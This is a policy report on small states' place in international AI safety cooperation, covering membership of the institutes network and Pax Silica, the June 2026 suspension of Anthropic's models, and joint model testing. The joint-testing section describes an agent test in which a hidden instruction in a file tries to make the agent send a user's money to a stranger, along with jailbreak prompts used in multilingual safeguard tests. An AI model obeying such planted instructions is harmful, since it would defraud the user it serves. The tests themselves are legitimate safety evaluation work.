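# Small states and the costs of staying outside international AI safety cooperation

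## Small states and the AI security groupings they can join

Governments cooperate internationally on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence by testing the most capable models, warning one another about attacks and dangerous abilities, and trying to agree on how to measure both. The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the British and American governments launched the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Since late 2025, some governments have also worked together to secure the chips, minerals and electricity that AI depends on.

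Few governments could do this work alone, because so few countries produce the models. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution). Other countries depend on what the developers and their home governments choose to share. The groupings described below are among the main channels for that sharing, and most small states are outside at least one of them.

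### What counts as small, and who counts as outside

A small state here means a country of roughly ten million people or fewer. The Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore founded at the United Nations in 1992, uses that limit, and its 108 members make up more than half of the UN. The limit is approximate. Rwanda takes part in the Forum although its population has grown to about 14 million, and Israel's population is almost exactly ten million.

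Other bodies use a much lower threshold. The World Bank and the Commonwealth both start from 1.5 million people but also include some larger countries, such as Jamaica, that share the same vulnerabilities. A strict limit of 1.5 million would exclude Singapore, Norway and New Zealand, and Estonia would only just qualify. Many scholars of international relations prefer to define a small state without a number, as the weaker party in a relationship whose terms it cannot change by itself.

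The term "middle power" is also disputed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no agreement on any of the terms from superpower down to small power. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some say in how others use the models. The definition doesn't depend on population, so a small state can meet it. Estonia, like Brazil and Chile, has to govern models made abroad "by companies it cannot license or tax". Small states therefore share some of their disadvantages in AI with much larger countries, but a small population adds tighter limits on staff, money and market size.

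An outsider is a state that does not belong to the grouping under discussion. A state can be an outsider to one grouping and a member of another. New Zealand, for example, belongs to one of the world's closest intelligence alliances but not to the main network of AI safety institutes.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement only listed things that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research, exchanging information and building tests together.

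The membership changed before the first meeting. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, but the list that US cabinet secretaries Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken announced in September 2024 left them out and added Kenya. Ten members held the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Germany and Italy have since taken part only through the EU's seat.

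Until December 2025 the grouping was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego that month the members dropped "safety" from the name and the UK became coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The members now say they work on the science of measuring AI. NIST (2026), the parent agency of the American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that the centre would continue to use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

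The Network meets alongside large research conferences, compares test methods and publishes what its members agree on. Its first best-practice guide came out around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose a test's objective and suitable benchmarks, and how to keep results comparable by controlling the settings and scoring. It also covers log-keeping and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The guide is advice for independent evaluators, and members are not obliged to follow it.

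Singapore is the only small state with its own seat. About fifteen of the EU's 27 members have fewer than ten million people, and the EU's AI Office represents them collectively. Norway, Switzerland, New Zealand and Costa Rica have neither their own seat nor representation through the EU.

No new member has joined the Network since its launch. The ten members that UK AISI listed in July 2026 are the same ten as in November 2024, although the announcement of the first meeting had called them the "initial" members. There is no sign of a published admission procedure. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found no formal rules on eligibility or on how members take decisions, and thought the Network better understood as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". Neither the British announcement of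 December 2025 nor the institute's account of July 2026 describes a way to apply. Kenya's entry is the only precedent, and it came through an American announcement. A small state that wants to join therefore has no criteria to meet and would have to persuade the existing members one by one.

Adan and her co-authors, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed replacing this vagueness with three tiers. Core members would be countries with an established safety institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything that members share. In return, they would contribute to running the Network and maintain strong cybersecurity. Associate members would be countries whose government efforts are still at an early stage. They would join working groups and see selected material, and could follow decisions without voting. Observers could be other governments,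 international organisations, universities or companies, and would contribute to particular projects.

The case for widening the Network was that no country is immune to AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons, and that more members would bring money, staff and legitimacy. The worry was that newcomers with less expertise and weaker security would slow down the most sensitive work. Fixed tiers could also offend governments placed lower than they expected. Adan and colleagues doubted that every country should build an institute merely to qualify, which "might be a wasteful duplication of resources", and mentioned regional institutes as an alternative. The associate tier was especially relevant to small states because it would have let them join before they had a large institute. The membership lists published since then contain only one class of member.

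### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is a grouping on AI and supply-chain security led by the US State Department. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The text, published in full in the Australian government's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". The signatories agree to cooperate on screening investments and preventing improper access to sensitive technology. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This promise to try is the closest the text comes to offering a benefit of membership. The declaration is nonbinding, as Tanner and colleagues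 note, and contains no programme for testing models.

Pax Silica has grown much faster than the Network. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026 and India in February. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed between March and May. Ten more joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, including the EU, Germany, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, bringing the total to 24 by Tanner and colleagues' count. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*. The difference is probably Italy, which signed at the end of July.

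The June summit also produced a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which observers had to endorse to attend. Thirty-five countries signed it. In the version published by the Japanese Foreign Ministry, the signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment", and plan joint work on energy, minerals, chips and data centres. A government can therefore associate itself with Pax Silica by taking a position on how lightly to regulate AI, without signing the supply-chain declaration.

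In November 2026, ten of the governments that had signed the original declaration also signed a San Francisco Declaration at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) lists the signers as the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, which were the first three countries to sign the original declaration after the founders. It is hard to tell from the list whether those three were included because they signed early or because of their capital and markets. Norway, Finland and Costa Rica had also signed the original declaration but were not among the ten. Bureaucracy Times also found that the signers had left open how they would carry out their commitments.

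China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The organization is too new to have a track record, but its stated aims are cooperation and global governance, open to all on the basis of the UN Charter.

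### The Five Eyes cyber agencies

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose intelligence services have shared intercepted communications since the years after the Second World War. New Zealand is the only small state among them. The membership has not changed since 1956, and there is no process for applying to join.

Each of the five has an agency that defends computer networks, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These agencies publish joint warnings and advice, including guidance in April 2024 on deploying AI systems securely. The advice is public and non-binding. Agencies from outside the alliance sometimes join them. Estonia, Norway and Singapore were among the eighteen countries whose agencies put their names to British-led guidelines on secure AI development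 in November 2023. Outsiders can therefore help draft the advice, but they have no standing claim to the intelligence behind it.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The two bodies that the General Assembly created with a single resolution in 2025 are open to every UN member. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 expert members from all five UN regions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. When the panel published its first report in July 2026, the chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, saying these would politicise the evidence.

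The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart to the panel. All 193 UN member states could take part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which the ambassadors of two small states, El Salvador and Estonia, chaired. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report an imbalance in the mandates, with the panel's lasting three years and the dialogue authorized to meet only once more. They also report that governments were the only group in the consultations beforehand to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

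A body open to every state is limited in what it can do. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, concluded that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica or its Chinese counterpart. It found technical agreement among other states more promising, and took up a proposal that Costa Rica made in Geneva. Under that proposal, interested states would agree by 2027 on "minimum viable interoperability": common terms, comparable risk classes, compatible incident reports, and tests that work in several languages. A small state could realistically pursue this through diplomacy because it doesn't require a domestic frontier developer, though it would not give anyone access to a model.

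### Degrees of belonging

Pax Silica has used more of the grades between founder and outsider than any other grouping. Singapore is a founder, and Norway and Costa Rica signed later. Estonia became an observer on 25 June 2026 and endorsed the AI Opportunity Statement the same day. The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) calls this statement the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", a name easily confused with that of the founding declaration. The ministry expected closer cooperation on hardware, minerals and energy, but mentioned no vote or right to see documents.

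Other states have endorsed the joint statement but have not joined the declaration. Bahrain's ambassador signed the statement in June, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Kauno diena's *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą dirbtinio intelekto srityje* reported that Lithuania had endorsed it too. Lithuania's case suggests that endorsement can be a step towards joining the declaration. By September, its foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, was saying in Washington that the country planned to do so (Daily Baltic's *Budrys*, 2026).

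The EU's signature complicates the count of participating states. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes a signature "on behalf of the EU", which gives Estonia and Lithuania an indirect link whether or not they sign themselves. The document does not explain what that link offers an individual member state. Finland, Sweden, Germany and Greece signed separately, so their governments evidently saw some value in doing so.

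The table gives the position of nine small states in late 2026. It leaves out the UN bodies, since all nine belong to the UN.

| State | The Network | Pax Silica | Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Member since 2024 | Founder; also signed the San Francisco Declaration | Outsider |
| Qatar | Outsider | Signatory since January 2026; also signed the San Francisco Declaration | Outsider |
| Finland | Through the EU | Signatory since April 2026 | Outsider |
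| Norway | Outsider | Signatory since May 2026 | Outsider |
| Costa Rica | Outsider | Signatory since June 2026 | Outsider |
| Estonia | Through the EU | Observer since June 2026; endorsed the AI Opportunity Statement; indirect link through the EU | Outsider |
| Lithuania | Through the EU | Endorsed the AI Opportunity Statement; planned in September 2026 to sign the declaration; indirect link through the EU | Outsider |
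| New Zealand | Outsider | Not a signatory; received an invitation to observe | Member |
| Switzerland | Outsider | Not a signatory | Outsider |

### Club goods and public goods

How much an outsider loses depends on what kind of good the members hold. One person's use of a public good leaves no less of it for others, and the supplier can't keep anyone out. A club good, a term that goes back to the economist James Buchanan's work in the 1960s, can also serve many users at once, but its holders can exclude outsiders.

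Anyone can download the Network's best-practice guide, so evaluators in New Zealand and Switzerland can use it as easily as those in Singapore, which is a member. But the two countries have no say in its contents. That could matter more in the next round, because the members intend to turn to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the methods for testing them are much less settled.

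The unpublished result of a test on an unreleased model is a club good: it can be copied freely, but the institute that ran the test can decide who receives it. The institute has reasons to limit sharing. Adan and colleagues pointed out that companies may be less willing to give an institute access to their models if they expect it to pass on the results, and that findings about cyberattacks bear on national security. They suggested that institutes might share methods for the most sensitive tests only where their governments already exchange intelligence. Singapore and Kenya could then belong to the Network but be excluded from a smaller group within it that shares these methods.

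One evaluation can produce both kinds of good. In a paper that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous details, such as data on chemical or biological weapons and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. Outsiders then learn how the test works without being able to repeat its most sensitive parts.

Chips are neither public goods nor club goods, because a processor installed in Norway is not available to Costa Rica. Members of a supply-chain grouping may therefore compete for the same stock even while they cooperate, and membership does not guarantee delivery. Access to a model over the internet is closer to a club good, because one more customer usually takes little from the rest and a government can block access at the border, as the US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models showed. Some club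 goods also become public after a while. If members learn of a software flaw two weeks before the maker publishes a fix, outsiders are exposed for those two weeks, and the harm depends on whether an attack comes in that time.

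## Access to the most advanced AI models

A government that uses a frontier model rarely has its own copy. Its staff send requests over the internet to computers run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer, its home government and the cloud company can each cut off access, sometimes without warning. In June 2026, users worldwide lost access to two of the most capable models within hours, which makes it possible to check whether belonging to a grouping protected anyone.

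### How a state gets access and how it loses it

A model's developer is the first to decide who may use it. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release it publicly. About 50 organisations got early access through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Two sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did not have the model in April, although other parts of the government were already using it.

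On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced early access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. The company looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a small state's own electricity grid or health service couldn't affect that many people, but an attack on a local company that supplies software worldwide might.

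The developer's home government can override these choices. The US government can do so through the Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. New restrictions normally go through public rule-making, but the bureau can avoid that delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The company then immediately needs a licence to supply the technology to the foreigners the letter covers. The bureau has already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

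It is unclear whether this power covers a model that people only use remotely. Export rules best fit a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when a customer abroad uses the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could reply that a rival can imitate a model by collecting enough of its answers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which Rozenshtein took as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. This uncertainty is little practical help to a foreign user, because the developer has to obey immediately and can only argue afterwards.

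The last step, switching off the model, affects more than chat users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that internal tools, software agents and customer systems may all send requests to a model automatically. Some of these connections switch to the newest version without anyone choosing it, so a tax office could depend on a suspended model without knowing it. Employers sometimes add their own restrictions. According to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, the bank JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff in Hong Kong.

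### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's foreign employees. The government had learned of an alleged way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the bypass minor.

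According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter four days later. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet it applied the restriction to all foreign nationals and to organisations incorporated outside the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department, which leads Pax Silica, therefore seems to have had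 no formal opportunity to request an exception for its signatories.

The US government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American companies and institutions qualified, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). His letter included no change to the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On the same day OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said it was delaying the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and limiting access to a small group of vetted partners. The government could evidently keep a new model from most foreign users without issuing an export order.

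On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement completely, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Customers of Anthropic's own services regained access before those who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a government that buys its AI from one of these clouds may be among the last to regain it.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the US government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government expanded access to important new models before release, threat reports before publication, and computing power for government tests. The company hoped that the arrangement might become a template for global coordination, but it made no similar promise to any other government.

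### Who kept Mythos and who got it back first

The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, which some of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations continued to use. Two American companies, the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, publicly confirmed that they still had it. Anthropic declined to comment, so it isn't clear whether any foreign government kept the preview. Some American officials apparently lost it. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), the National Security Agency's red teams, which test systems by trying to break into them, had lost access to Mythos. Their authority to use it had come through Glasswing.

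Reports conflict on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access before the order. heise online, citing Bloomberg, listed it among the organisations that lost access because of the order. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* quoted an ENISA official in early June as saying it had no active access yet. Anthropic had offered access after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. The two sides were still discussing how to do this when they met on 18 June, six days after the order, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

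ENISA therefore most likely lost an offer rather than a working service. If the EU had finished its security arrangements in May, the agency might have received the preview version and kept it through June. The American order and a slow start in Europe both contributed to the delay.

Canada moved faster, and its AI minister confirmed in early June that the government had joined Glasswing through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI through Project Glasswing* (2026). After the restrictions ended, the British institute was the first foreign government body publicly known to have used Mythos 5. It included the model in tests between 25 and 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. ENISA followed in September. The table shows what is publicly known about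 government access to successive versions.

| Government body | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Some from April, though not the civilian cyber agency at first | US organisations regained access from 26 June | Some had it before release |
| UK AI Security Institute | From April | Testing it by 25 July | Did not have it before release |
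| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | From early June | Not public | Not public |
| ENISA | Had an offer, but no active access in early June | Testing it by 10 September | Did not have it in September |

None of these bodies belongs to a small state, although ENISA works for all 27 EU members, including the small ones. Small states appear only in the reports about private and other organisations. The Financial Times named 14 countries whose organisations joined Glasswing in June, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*. The list included New Zealand and Switzerland, as well as Sweden and Belgium, which are slightly too large to count as small states here.

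### Whether membership protected anyone

The June order treated members of the groupings no better than outsiders. The UK belongs to the Network, Pax Silica and the Five Eyes, and its institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order covered British officials on the same terms as everyone else. It also covered Canada, whose government had joined Glasswing days before. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) described how Canadians took the order as a warning about relying on American technology.

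In December, the Pax Silica founders said they would try to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology. On 26 June, the second day of the Pax Silica summit in Washington, Lutnick used the same term for the American organisations that regained access to Mythos 5. New Zealand had hoped to discuss early access at the summit.

Fable 5 became available to every country again on the same day, so countries outside the Network waited no longer than members. Mythos 5 came back at different times. American organisations had it from 26 June and the British institute had it by late July, but ENISA was not confirmed to be testing it until 10 September. The British institute probably got access before ENISA because it had already tested Anthropic's models and had secure arrangements in place. Membership cannot explain the difference, since the UK and the EU both belong to the Network.

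The list of countries in the June expansion also counts against the idea that membership decides access. Nine of the fourteen had not signed the Pax Silica declaration by 2 June, and New Zealand and Switzerland were also outside the Network. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica and a member of the Network, was not on the list. Finland, Norway and Qatar had all signed the declaration but were not on the list either.

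This is weak evidence about any single country. The list came from press reports and probably left some countries out, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15. An organisation with access also has no obvious duty to share what it finds with its government. But if Anthropic or the US government had made membership a condition, organisations in New Zealand and Switzerland could not have joined. All fourteen countries have close relations with the United States, which may have mattered more than whether they had signed a declaration.

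The equal treatment in June was partly an accident. The order would have let Americans keep using both models, and Anthropic cut them off only because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which countries they are in. If providers learn to do this quickly, the Commerce Department could license a model for some allies and withhold it from other countries. Membership might then bring an advantage. This is a prediction, since the only such order so far treated all foreign countries alike.

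### Access in late 2026

For ordinary purposes, small states have regained the access they had before the order, because developers sell their general-use models almost everywhere. Developers still provide versions with fewer safeguards, which are the most useful for finding security flaws, only to organisations they have approved.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order of 2 June that would give the US government a voluntary preview of new models before any other trusted partner. The threshold that determines which models are covered is classified, so outsiders can't tell in advance whether a particular model will reach them late.

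Even the UK has since lost some of its early access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relied on the Financial Times, called this the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The decision raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, and one omission does not establish a trend. But the UK has an experienced institute and belongs to every American-led grouping described above, so a small state that joined the same groupings could hardly expect more secure access.

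The EU's experience in September suggests that access depends a good deal on the individual developer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. It got Mythos 5 at around the same time, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then a newer version existed, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA did not have it.

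European law may have helped bring about the agreement with Anthropic. On 2 August the EU AI Act's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models became enforceable, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. It has not said whether this pressure led to the agreement. A small state outside the EU would find it hard to apply similar pressure, since a developer could leave its market and lose little revenue.

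Small states inside the EU benefit indirectly from whatever ENISA learns. The Commission and ENISA are also planning common arrangements for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform, which they expect to finish by the end of 2026. If the platform works, the EU should be able to accept the next offer of access without spending another summer on the security terms.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

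Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run them. A government that has downloaded such an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer later stops offering it or a foreign government imposes export controls. But the government has to find its own chips or rent them, have staff to keep the system running, and accept a less capable model.

Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026) quotes Andrew Strait, a senior official at the UK AI Security Institute, as saying that in mid-2026 open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. Counting from April, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would then appear between September and November. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast more cautiously that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months,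 or between December 2026 and June 2027. Some of those companies might keep their models closed. Anthropic has released two newer versions since the preview, so an open model that matched the preview would still be behind.

A delay of half a year probably makes little difference for drafting, translation and routine programming. Users who lost Fable 5 in June could also turn to other closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic compared several models on a few routine security tasks that month, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 did as well as Fable 5. That result is weak evidence about harder work, because Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model also completed one of the tasks.

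The delay does more harm in cyber defence. Defenders with early access can look for and repair flaws before attackers have tools of the same quality. A state that waits for an equally capable open-weight model loses this head start, because attackers can download the model at the same time. They can also run it without the monitoring that a closed service provides.

Outsiders get some of the benefit of that head start for free. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and when a company repairs a widely used product, its customers in every country can install the update. A small state faces a larger risk from software that hardly anyone else uses, such as a national identity register or a tax system, because a foreign Glasswing partner has little reason to examine it. The state could check such systems itself with generally available models, and Anthropic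 offers the search tools it built for Glasswing to trusted security teams on request. Anthropic says verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws now slows defenders down more than finding them, so even a government without early access can reduce its exposure by installing updates quickly.

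## Test results, threat warnings and military cooperation

A state that can't test a new model itself can still learn from governments that have. Those governments also warn one another about attacks and develop military AI together. They publish part of this work and share the rest only among themselves, so what an outsider loses depends on how much they withhold.

### The Network's joint tests

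The Network's members have published reports on three joint testing exercises. They mainly wanted to learn how to test models consistently. The reports describe no tests of unreleased models.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school maths problems and reading. In the maths test, the model initially scored 89.9% in Singapore's run and 96.4% in the American one. The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text the model could write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Small differences in method also affected the reading scores. The American institute gave the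 model more detailed instructions and had it reason step by step, and its score was more than nine points higher than the British one.

Singapore discovered its error because two other teams had run the same test and shared their logs. An evaluator in Norway or New Zealand can read about that mistake and avoid it, but has no standing partners to help catch the next one. Having such partners is the most concrete benefit of membership documented in published sources.

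The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili. The institutes prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Singapore ran all the tests, and people at each institute then rated the answers in their own languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10–15%, and weakest against jailbreaks. The report names both models but doesn't show which results belong to which, so a ministry can't use it to choose between them, although the institutes that took part must know which is which.

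In July 2025 the members published a third exercise, on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaking sensitive information, in nine languages including English. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger of the two agents passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to operate a tool. The institutes ran each test only once. Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with the human raters in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

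A separate part of the exercise, led by the UK, dealt with hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on the same cybersecurity tasks, then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the success rate.

Not every participant ran a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the roles of all ten members across the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them and scored them by its own rules. There are no documented model runs by Kenya or Canada in any of the exercises. Canada is a rich country, so money alone can't explain this, and the documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. A small state that joined could end up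 translating prompts and rating answers, which is useful experience but wouldn't enable it to repeat the tests on its own.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. Since then, members may have tested models together privately, but outsiders have not missed any published joint tests.

### Shared methods and free tools

Outsiders learn about the members' discussions after a short delay. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and agreed on eight principles, which they published on 13 February 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test. They should check transcripts for faults, state how uncertain the results are and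 consider different languages and cultures. The members left five questions open, including how much to publish and how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

Outsiders did not take part in the discussions, but they had another way to influence the result. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) noted that the consensus reflected much of the American centre's own work, such as a draft guide on automated tests that was then open for public comment. An evaluator in Switzerland could comment on that draft. Members have more direct influence, though mostly over non-binding advice.

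UK AISI reports that by the Seoul meeting in July 2026, members had written papers on some of the open questions. The French institute's paper is the most useful for a small team. It recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. The team can then start with a cheap, simple test and investigate further only if that test finds something.

Members also give away much of the software they use:

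| Free resource | Published by | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK | Running and scoring tests, including tests of agents |
| Moonshot | Singapore | Running tests; includes the translated prompts from the second exercise |
| HiBayES | UK | Estimating how far settings and chance affect a result |
| Cyber evaluation code | United States | Running a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges |
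| Joint reports and best-practice guide | The Network | Copying methods and avoiding known mistakes |

An outsider can use these to test any model it can buy or download. It still lacks results from before a model's release, when a serious finding could delay the launch or lead the developer to change the safeguards. The British institute has such results for some models, but there is no public evidence that other members receive them through the Network.

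The Network has also done less than its supporters hoped. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site from before the first meeting in 2024, suggested that members might respond jointly to AI emergencies and recognise each other's test results. The accounts of San Diego and Seoul mention neither arrangement. A loss to outsiders is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and no published case shows an outsider adopting a dangerous model because it lacked a member's test results.

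### How a warning about a software flaw travels

Warnings lose their value much faster than test methods do. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's maker, in every major operating system and web browser. It helped find 271 flaws in Firefox alone, according to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), a reposted RUSI commentary. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, list Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the first organisations with access. Several of these companies make the software the model was searching, so a company could find flaws in its own products.

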